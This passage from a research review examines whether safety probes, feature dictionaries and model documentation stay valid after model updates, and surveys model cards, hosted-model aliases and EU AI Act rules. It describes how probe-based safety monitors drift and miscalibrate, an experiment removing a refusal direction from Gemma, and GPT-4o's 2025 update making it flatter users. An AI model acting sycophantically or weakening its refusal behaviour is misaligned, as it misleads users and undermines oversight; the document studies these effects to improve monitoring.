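Tsatsos reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a probe can often be reused. The study covered four base models and two released successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. All three models in a family have the same architecture. Tsatsos fitted the probes on XSTest and always tested them on types of prompt that were not in the probes' training data.

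The rotations in the table are changes in the "safety direction", which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: AUC change | Chat: rotation | Chat: AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
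| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The AUC changes ran from −0.011 to +0.027 and had no clear relation to the angle. On OR-Bench, a separate collection that includes harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, they ran from −0.015 to +0.053. Tsatsos doesn't claim that the probes work exactly as well as before. The uncertainty on XSTest allows for a loss of about 0.045 in the worst case, and probably somewhat more, because the eight test rounds share most of their training prompts.

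Distillation also rotated 38 other directions by comparable amounts. Tsatsos built these in the same way as the safety direction, but from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Documentation that said only "the safety direction rotated by 35 degrees" would be accurate, but readers might wrongly infer that the training had targeted safety.

In the simple model from the theory section, a rotation of 30 to 35 degrees would leave a probe with 82% to 86% of the available separation between the groups. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, which may be because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights. The successors also separated the two groups slightly better than the base models did, which would offset some of the loss. These estimates are rough. For the chat models, the probes kept more than the simple model predicts in two families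 and less in the other two.

How much the activations changed varied greatly with the training method. In an earlier run, Tsatsos compared the activations for each prompt before and after an update. The average cosine similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96 for the distilled models. For checkpoints that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning alone, the average was at least 0.9998, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Llama-3.1-8B has successors of both kinds, so the same architecture description applies to a nearly unchanged model and a heavily changed one.

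This is consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. But the checkpoints all came from one project, and Tsatsos points out that they can't support conclusions about reinforcement learning in general. Tsatsos left them out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

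### Why the two studies agree

The disagreement mostly disappears when the studies are compared on the same measure. Both include the update from Llama-3.1-8B to its chat model. Tsatsos found that the AUC rose by 0.017 on XSTest, and Shire and Kim found that it rose by 0.004 on their own prompts. Both results show that the ranking survived. Shire and Kim also found that the number of harmless prompts reaching the old threshold doubled, both on their own prompts and on XSTest's safe ones.

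Tsatsos's main test has no threshold, but a smaller analysis used the probe's default threshold, a score of zero, and its results resemble Shire and Kim's. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming requests in OR-Bench. The share rose to between 38% and 68% on the distilled models.

After most of these updates, the statement "the probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones" would have stayed roughly as true as before, but "the probe flags 1% of harmless requests" could be badly wrong. Both statements come from measurements of the same probe, and a developer could easily put them side by side in a model card.

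The increase in false positives also depends on which harmless prompts are tested. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the false-positive rate on Shire and Kim's ordinary test prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts about twice as often. In one layer of Mistral-7B, the probe flagged 5% of XSTest's safe prompts in the base model and 48% in the chat model. Users who ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, would notice the difference much sooner than users who ask for a recipe.

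General similarity measures do not help much in predicting any of this. One widely used score, centered kernel alignment, compares how two models arrange the same inputs and is 1 if the arrangements match. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, it was at least 0.993 at every layer Shire and Kim tested, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled.

### Feature dictionaries from base to chat models

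Researchers have also tried to reuse feature dictionaries across released versions. In an early attempt, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied dictionaries from a middle layer of each of three small base models to the corresponding chat models (*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*).

In Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. The dictionary worked about as well for Qwen 1.5 0.5B but failed for Gemma v1 2B, where the chat model's weights were unusually far from the base model's. In all three models, the dictionaries couldn't reproduce some extreme activations, under 1% of the total and mostly at the start of a text, so the researchers had to exclude them. In Mistral, they could fix this by training the base model's dictionary on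 5 million more tokens, compared with the 800 million needed to train a new one.

They took the result as evidence that the activations of base and chat models are often very similar. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that this explanation is incomplete. They tested dictionaries on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each. The share of variation the dictionaries left unexplained rose by about 5% when the text changed from ordinary web text to chat conversations, and by only another 2% to 3% when the chat model replaced the base model on the same conversations. So more than half of the increase came from the text rather than from the new weights.

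They then looked at tokens for which the two models' activations differed substantially (cosine below 0.9), which were roughly 13% to 17% of all tokens. The dictionaries still described the chat model's activations reasonably well, but with different features. The overlap, measured as the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Because the dictionaries use 100 features per token, this means the two models shared between about 18 and 67 of them.

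Galichin and colleagues use the term "feature drift" for cases where the same directions remain useful but become active in different situations. A crosscoder can misclassify this kind of change as a new feature.

Their main example is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. For both the base model and the chat model, they listed the 64 features most specific to harmful requests, and only 5 features were on both lists. They combined each list into an approximate refusal direction and removed that direction from the chat model while it answered harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's features, but only to about 70% with the base model's.

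The dictionary and its labels can therefore go out of date separately. The dictionary's directions may still describe the chat model's activations well after a label such as "responds to harmful requests" has become false. Galichin and colleagues studied only one behavior in one model this closely, and their chat features only partly matched the true refusal direction (a cosine of 0.51). New dictionaries trained on the chat models also did about 9% better than the old ones, and some new features could account for part of that gap.

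### Checking the old threshold

Someone who has kept the harmless prompts used to set a probe's threshold can retest that threshold without labelling anything new. The simplest way is to run the prompts through the updated model and count how many have probe scores that reach the threshold.

Shire and Kim also developed an estimated-rate check, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores. It treats the scores as normally distributed and compares the shares expected above the threshold T:

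G = (1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)) / (1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀))

μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Suppose the scores for harmless prompts had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2.33, about 1% of these prompts would reach it. If an update raises the mean to 0.4 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold is 1.61 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 5.4% of the prompts should reach it. G is about 5.4, so the check raises an alarm.

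The standard deviation is included because a shift in the mean explains only some of the changes. Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then compared the resulting false-positive rate with the actual rate. In the updates that started from a base model, the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 120 combinations of update and layer. Shifting and rescaling came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 103 of these, while shifting alone did so in only 32. Both calculations require scores from the new model, so neither can predict an update's effect in advance.

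They compared the check with three alternatives across 156 combinations of update and layer. The second column shows how often each check caught cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. The third shows how often it correctly passed the other cases.

| Check | Changed thresholds caught | Unchanged thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUC (Duan's criteria) | 1.9% | 100% |
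| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count on stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The last check is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution. It raised false alarms in nearly half of the unaffected cases because the scores can change without many prompts crossing the threshold. The estimated rate and the direct count need the same prompts and performed about equally well, so the direct count seems better for most users because it is easier to explain and report. But with only 200 stored prompts, where 1% is two prompts, the estimate was better at telling affected cases from unaffected ones.

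### Re-setting the threshold

If the rate has changed, the user can keep the probe and choose a new threshold that 1% of the stored prompts reach in the updated model. In the updates that started from a base model, this brought the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The realigned probes in the previous section often missed the target even though their AUC was fine, so the simpler fix of resetting the threshold works better for controlling the false-positive rate.

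Setting a new threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. With the new threshold, the probe flagged 35% of harmful requests in Mistral-7B's chat model, compared with 40% in the base model. On the second dataset, it flagged 63%, compared with 71%. In the other updates, the detection rate stayed close to the old value or rose. The developer would therefore have to measure the detection rate again, which requires labelled harmful requests.

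Another repair leaves the threshold alone and recalculates the averages and standard deviations that the probe uses to rescale activations. The result depends on how many of the prompts used are harmful. With the probe's original training prompts, half of them harmful, the false-positive rate was between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. With a sample resembling real traffic, in which 1% of requests were harmful, it was between about 5 and 24 times the target, and in eight of nine cases that was worse than leaving the probe unchanged. The original averages came from a half-harmful set, so recalculating them from mostly harmless prompts makes ordinary requests score as more harmful.

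For any of these repairs, a developer has to keep more than a model card usually contains. The updated model has to process the stored prompts, so a record of the threshold and the prompts' old scores isn't enough. The developer also needs access to the new model's activations at the probe's layer, and the prompts must come from the same population as those used to set the original threshold. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which re-setting the threshold on a different population of prompts left the false-positive rate off target.

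## Surveys of model cards and observations of hosted services

Few developers publish the prompts and probe settings needed to check an old threshold. People who use a model through a company's servers usually can't read its activations, so they depend on what the company writes and what they can infer from its answers.

### What model cards record about change

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found that only 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 had cards, although those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 47% had an evaluation section.

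Liang and colleagues found that only about a third of training sections, or roughly a quarter of all cards, even described the training data. To test whether better cards attract users, one of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads rose moderately. Each card took about 40 minutes, which is enough time to collect design statements and published training details but hardly enough to measure anything inside a model.

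*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found cards for 67% of them, with a median length of 238 words. Cards tended to get shorter and rely more on templates as developers built new models from old ones, even though a fine-tuned model has more history to explain than its parent.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with guidelines on AI ethics. Five were cards that earlier studies had praised, and five were for models that were trending in early 2025. None of the ten had any information on explainability. Citing an earlier study by Bhat and colleagues, Puhlfürß and colleagues report that developers log only basic version numbers and modification dates.

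Ten cards are a very small sample, and the larger *AI Transparency Atlas* found interpretability information in some cards. Puhlfürß and colleagues also define explainability in terms of the explanations a model gives its users and how developers tested them, so a developer could document both without describing any internal representations.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75% had some safety-specific fields. But developers often wrote general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing what they had tested. The number of safety-related keywords depended mostly on the developer. Among these 500 models, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation.

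Chae and colleagues are particularly concerned about what they call "hidden heritage". A developer can train a model on another model's text, copy that other model's preferences, or use it to grade answers. Developers rarely disclose this in a standard form, so users can't tell whether a model's way of refusing requests came from another model. Chae and colleagues don't count how many of the 500 models have such undisclosed influences, but if a card omits a distillation step, readers have no reason to suspect a change like the rotations of 30 to 35 degrees that Tsatsos measured in distilled models.

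### What the base-model field leaves out

Developers can record part of a model's ancestry in the `base_model` field. In Hugging Face's guide, the sample entry for a fine-tuned model is `HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta`, which gives the account and repository names but no commit, the identifier of one saved state of the repository. If the account's owner later replaces the weights, the same entry will lead to different weights. Someone who downloads the parent for a model-diffing study could then compare the fine-tuned model with the wrong checkpoint. The guide's sample entry for a benchmark result gives the task, dataset, score and source, but also omits the commit for the tested weights.

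The field also covers only the origin of the weights. For DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, an entry naming only Llama would be correct but would omit R1, the model that shaped the new behavior. The guide's list of relationships does not include distillation.

Many developers leave the field empty. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on storing models efficiently, reports that 74.2% of the 2.75 million repositories on the site in March 2026 had no information about their model family. Even among the top fifth by downloads, more than half had none. The figure overstates the number of omissions because some developers trained their models from scratch and had no parent to name. Some existing entries are also wrong because users copy metadata from other repositories or edit it by hand.

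When a card's metadata omits the parent model's name, the main text sometimes includes it. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a method that ignores the metadata, extracts every model name from the main text and ranks the names in order of appearance. On 2,055 models with known parents, most of them fine-tunes, the first name was the correct parent in 54.2% of cases.

Omissions also add up over generations. Laufer and colleagues describe a five-generation family of 147 models descended from IBM's Granite 3.1. If one developer in such a chain leaves the field empty, users of every later model lose the connection to the original. Merging makes the history even harder to follow because a merged model has several parents. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses the term "lineage mirages" for cases where missing metadata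 obscures a model's true history.

A correct entry may not identify the most similar model either. *TensorDex* stored five variants of Qwen2.5-3B, each as its differences from another model. Using the original base model for all five saved 29% of the space, while choosing the best match for each variant saved 47%. Some variants were evidently closer to each other than to the base model, at least in the bit patterns that affect compression.

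### How often developers revise the card

Version numbers could help users notice a change, but few developers include them in a model's name. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) found version numbers in the names of only 6.64% of 52,227 language models. They sorted the changes into nine categories and found no significant difference between major versions (such as v2) and minor ones (such as v1.2) in any category, so the numbers were a poor guide to what had changed. They suspect that developers often choose the numbers arbitrarily. Developers also tend to put each version in a separate repository, which splits up the model's history.

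It is harder to find out how often developers revise a card after changing the weights. In Ajibode and colleagues' data, about 41% of file changes were to weight files and 11% to documentation. These shares don't show whether the two kinds of change happened together, because one repository may have dozens of weight changes and another none.

Weight files changed in 32.81% of the models and documentation changed in 25.81%. Even if every model with a documentation change also had a weight change, 21% of the models with changed weights would have no recorded change to their documentation. The true share could be much higher, since some developers probably edited a card without changing the weights.

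*How do Machine Learning Models Change?* supports the more favorable view that weight changes often come with README changes, but it gives no rate. Its counts also seem to include the first upload of each file. Among about 380,000 models, it found 381,570 changes to `.gitattributes`, almost exactly one per model, and developers rarely need to edit this housekeeping file. It found only 224,789 changes to README files. Many of the joint changes could therefore be first uploads of the weights and card together, which don't show whether developers update the card after retraining.

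The timing of changes supports the same conclusion. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) reports a mean of 52.6 days between commits, but a median of only 27 minutes. Such short gaps look more like a developer finishing an upload, or software saving weights during training, than someone returning to a released model.

Other works give a more pessimistic view, with little more evidence. *AI Transparency Atlas* states in its introduction that major updates rarely lead to new documentation, but doesn't present this as a measurement. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) makes a similar claim, based on a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues, and adds that even a revised card may lack the detail users need to anticipate a model's new behavior.

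Recent large surveys leave open whether developers revise a model's card after changing its weights. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 31 features of 66,909 models, including the length of the card and whether it reported results, but none that shows this. Researchers could find out by comparing the hashes of the weight files in successive commits and checking whether the README changed soon after the weights did.

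### System cards and the snapshots they describe

The system cards of large commercial models are much longer than most model cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than 200 pages. Even in a card this long, it can be unclear which weights a result describes.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, tried to match the latest safety report from each of nine companies to the model that customers could use. They looked for a snapshot, a fixed version with its own identifier, that customers could request by name. One of them scored the companies and the other checked the evidence, so the scores don't come from two independent ratings. Only Anthropic identified the tested snapshot in this way, and it received only partial credit.

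OpenAI's card for GPT-5, like some other model cards, doesn't specify which snapshot produced its safety results. It reports them for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, which are names for branches of the product, although customers could request a dated snapshot, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. If OpenAI released another dated snapshot, a reader couldn't tell which of the two the card described.

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 states that the company ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores among several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. If three snapshots scored 40%, 55% and 48% on such a test, and Anthropic released the third, the card would report 55%. Using the highest score is sensible for a safety decision because it makes underestimating the model's capabilities less likely, but in this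 example the score doesn't measure the released weights.

The same question applies to findings about a model's internals. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reports model diffing across a series of checkpoints, and customers can use at most one of them. A reader would need to know whether each internal finding also holds for the last checkpoint. Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard has no section on internal findings, so it doesn't show how often companies report them or which weights they studied.

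Companies do better at comparing the behavior of successive models, and six of the nine publish safety comparisons. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reports how refusals and safety results changed from Gemini 3 Pro. Companies issue corrections less systematically. In its card for Grok 4.1, xAI corrected an error in its earlier reporting. Unless a company also amends the older document, anyone who reads only that one will still find the wrong figure.

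### Aliases and pinned versions

A program that uses a hosted model sends the model's name with each request. The name can be an alias, which the provider can redirect to a different model, or a pinned version, which the provider promises to keep for one snapshot.

Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* describes a redirection of this kind. From May 30, 2026, the company, which hosts models from many developers, planned to send requests for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to Kimi K2.6. A customer who missed the notice and whose program requested `kimi-k2.5` would get answers from the newer model, at a higher price. Cloudflare planned to use the old name as an alias, even though its version number makes it look pinned.

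Kimi K2.5 was the only one of the 18 models on Cloudflare's list with a named replacement. Customers would normally notice that a model had been withdrawn because their requests would fail, but they may not notice a redirect because they still get plausible answers. Cloudflare did give advance notice and advised customers to check whether K2.6 suited them.

Abraham and Bucknall define a "silent update" as a change that the provider doesn't disclose with a named version and a date. Their definition also covers changes outside the weights, such as a new safety filter or a new system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to every request). They found that DeepSeek had kept the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024 while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in 19 months. A refusal rate measured in the first month would have come from a different model than the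 one served under that name a year later.

Even specialists can find it hard to recognise an alias. Abraham and Bucknall use `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias in one passage, but explain in another that Anthropic's names from the 4.6 generation onward refer to fixed snapshots, although the names no longer include a date.

The table shows how many of the nine companies followed each practice.

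| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Publishes a changelog | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents how to pin a version | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias currently refers to | 2 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Identifies the tested snapshot by a name customers can request | 1 (in part) |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

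Most of the changelogs cover new models and prices. Three or four companies (the paper gives both numbers) also document how the behavior of a particular version changed. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses, so measurements made through the API may not apply to it.

Customers who request a pinned model name must trust the provider to serve that model. A response may include a dated identifier, but customers can't inspect the weights, system prompt or filters behind it. Setting the temperature to zero, which reduces random variation between answers, makes one snapshot's answers more repeatable but doesn't prevent the provider from replacing the snapshot.

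The same model can also differ between hosts. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and several companies offer it. Together AI states that it runs the model in a four-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed quantization for individual models. In Duan's tests, quantization alone rarely damaged a probe's AUC, but a customer who doesn't know the precision can't tell whether those results apply.

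Another host, Replicate, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall regard this as the strongest link between a test and a hosted model in their sample. If a safety report included the hash, a customer could request the tested version years later. The customer would still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names, but an accidental mix-up would be much less likely.

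### Comparing answers over time

Without access to the weights, outsiders can ask a model the same questions at different times and compare the answers. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each number in a list was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which many people took as proof that the model had become less capable.

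Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number on the list was prime. When they added composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version could really tell the two apart. The model's default answer had changed, and testing only primes made this look like a lost ability. Chen and colleagues had also found that far less of the June version's code ran without editing, but one reason was that it had started to put formatting marks around the code. Later versions of their study included composite numbers.

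In the prime-number result, the share of "composite" answers changed completely, but the model was poor at telling prime and composite numbers apart both before and after. A probe shows a similar pattern when all its scores move past its threshold. A developer who documents a change in behavior should therefore test both positive and negative cases, just as a probe's detection rate is hard to interpret without its false-positive rate.

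Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a more general comparison in *Model Equality Testing*. It applies to open models, for which a tester can run the published weights and compare the answers with those from a commercial host. Since a model can give a different answer each time, the tester collects many answers to each prompt and compares the two distributions. In simplified form, the measure is

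D = S(host, host) + S(reference, reference) − 2 × S(host, reference)

Here S is the average similarity of two answers drawn from the named sources. For example, if the average similarity is 0.6 between two answers from the host, 0.6 between two from the reference model, and 0.5 between one from each, then D is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both sources produce the same distribution of answers, D should be close to zero. The tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times to see how large D gets by chance.

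Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced a different distribution from the published weights. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could have been retraining, quantization, a different way of choosing tokens or a software error. A closed model has no published weights, so a tester can only compare its new answers with old ones that somebody saved.

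Detecting changes in rare behaviors also requires many prompts. With a standard test, a tester needs about 200 prompts at each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 20%, and about 2,300 for a rise from 1% to 2%. Abraham and Bucknall cite newer methods by Cai and colleagues (2025) and Chauvin and colleagues (2026) that aim to detect unannounced changes efficiently.

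Testers may also face legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall judged that the terms of six of the nine companies could restrict benchmarking. Cohere explicitly prohibits use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five have broader clauses about competing products, which might not apply to a university researcher but could still discourage one.

### Two incidents

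Companies' own reports can identify causes that outsiders can't. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company started to reverse the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the reward signal that previously kept flattery in check. Before release, the model had done well in standard evaluations, but none of them specifically tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

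The update changed the weights, but users saw the same name, GPT-4o, throughout. A complete training record would have included the new reward signal, but OpenAI knew about that signal and still didn't predict its effect. The incident also shows the limits of measured statements, because the existing test results were accurate but couldn't reveal a behavior that none of the tests covered.

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced this to three overlapping infrastructure faults. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst hour. The second, a configuration error on other servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a bug in a compiler (software that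 translates programs for the hardware), sometimes made the system overlook the most probable next token.

None of the three faults required new weights, so a hash of the weight files would have stayed the same throughout. The compiler bug affected the choice of the next token, which happens after the model's layers have computed their activations, so it would not have changed a probe's scores for a given text. A fault earlier in the calculation could have changed them. A complete record for a hosted model would therefore have to include the serving software and its settings as well as the checkpoint.

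The two incidents could have looked much alike to users, since in both cases a service kept its name but began to give worse answers. Even an observer who knew that the weights had changed couldn't tell from the answers how the model's internal representations had changed. After the GPT-4o update, the model might have represented users' approval along a new direction, or it might have kept the old direction and relied on it more. Galichin and colleagues found a case of the second kind in Gemma, where existing features became active in different situations. A monitor that uses a probe for flattery might fail if the direction were new, but still work if the model had kept the old one.

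Stable answers are weak evidence that a model's internals have stayed the same. In one of Dingeto's experiments, a model's activations lost information while its ability to predict text didn't change.

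## Legal texts: when a changed model needs new documentation

Users of a hosted model usually can't inspect its weights, but a law can require the developer to document the model and update the documents after a change. The EU AI Act has detailed rules of this kind for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and a separate set for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Both sets apply mainly to the "provider", the company that develops the system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

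Only the rules for general-purpose models apply so far. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers have had documentation duties since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before the duties began.

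An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 delays the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, gives the delay as 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 12 months for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

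### What the documents must contain

The European Commission's *Article 11*, an online copy of the amended law, requires the provider of a high-risk system to write its technical documentation before the system goes on the market and then keep it up to date. Small and medium-sized companies may give the same information in a simplified form, which the Commission must design. The July amendments extended this option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. The European Commission's *Article 53* imposes the equivalent duty for general-purpose models. Neither article specifies which changes make a document out of date or how quickly the provider must revise it.

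The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the documentation for high-risk systems. The list for general-purpose models, Annex XI, covers architecture, training, data, computing resources and energy consumption, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The table sorts the main items by kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
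|---|---|---|
| Design statement | Intended purpose, architecture, main design choices, required hardware | Intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats |
| Training record | Development steps, use of pre-trained models, training data and labelling, relevant changes since release | Training methods, origin and selection of data, computing resources |
| Measured statement | Test reports, overall accuracy, accuracy for particular groups | Evaluation results |

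For high-risk systems, Annex IV requires test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, and an explanation of how the current version relates to earlier ones. A careful reader could therefore tell which version a result describes, which is often impossible with a model card. But Annex IV doesn't require a hash of the weights, so matching a result to a version depends on the provider's own version names and dates.

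No item in Annex IV requires a description of internal representations. The closest requirement is to describe "the relevance of the different parameters". If "parameters" meant weights, a provider might have to inspect the trained model to comply. But the phrase appears among the design specifications, next to what the system optimises for, so a provider could reasonably respond with a design statement. The annex also requires measures that help people interpret the system's outputs, which a provider can supply without studying activations.

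A provider might still have to document an internal measurement indirectly. If a high-risk system used a probe to block harmful requests, the probe would be part of how the provider controls the system, which Annex IV covers. The probe's error rates would then presumably belong in the test reports, and an update that invalidated its threshold would make those reports outdated.

Many open models are exempt from these duties. A provider doesn't have to write the technical documentation for a general-purpose model if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, unless the model has "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The justification is that publishing the weights, architecture and usage information already makes a model transparent. This is a fair argument for internal representations, because anyone with the skills can measure the weights directly.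 The exemption is less helpful to users who rely on the model card, because it lets the provider keep an old one.

### Substantial modification

Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. After a "substantial modification", the law treats it as a new system, so it needs a new assessment as well as revised documentation. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider.

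Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the system passed its assessment. The definition has no test for how many weights changed or whether the architecture is different.

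In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer uses a system to rank job applicants and regularly retrains it on the past twelve months of applications. The purpose and type of data stay the same, but the differences in accuracy between demographic groups may change. Schnurr treats this as an unclear case. The legal question is whether the retrained system still meets requirements such as those on accuracy. An unchanged architecture doesn't settle this, so the retailer would have to test the new weights.

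Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a company needn't repeat tests for aspects of a product that a modification didn't affect, as Schnurr explains. This guidance is harder to apply to a neural network than to a washing machine. A new door is unlikely to change the machine's motor, but training a model on one subject can affect how it handles another. In Duan's experiments, the subject of the training didn't reliably predict which probes would fail. A provider may therefore have to run at least a quick test of each important property before it can justify skipping the full test.

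An update can also affect a system that nobody modified. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one vendor's system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another vendor's system uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. The first vendor retrains its system on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system's code and weights stay the same, but its vendor validated it with the old risk scores, so it may now perform worse. A frozen probe has the same problem when the underlying model changes. Schnurr adds that the Act contains little about how companies should notify each other of such changes.

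Small updates can also add up. Suppose a safety filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and each of ten updates multiplies that rate by 1.2. After the tenth, the rate is about 6.2% (1.2¹⁰ times the original), even though no single update looks alarming. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. For the check to work, the provider would have to compare the current version with the one that passed the assessment, not only the previous version.

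Schnurr wants the regime to generally exclude routine updates, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. His paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in fewer reassessments, though the worry about discouraging improvements is reasonable. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidance on which updates the regime covers. Schnurr proposes that it cover new functions that create risks, significant changes in performance, and significant changes in properties such as bias, robustness or interpretability. The last category might include an update that made a model's internals harder to read, but he doesn't explain how to measure such a change.

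### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in the first one. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes, the technical means of keeping the system compliant, and the relevant test reports.

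The protection this gives depends on how specific the plan is. "We will retrain the model on new data" would cover almost any update without describing the result. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. He also argues that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so a vague plan shouldn't excuse an update that creates new risks.

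The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan contains a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining procedure, the performance tests and their acceptance criteria, and how the update will reach users. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol.

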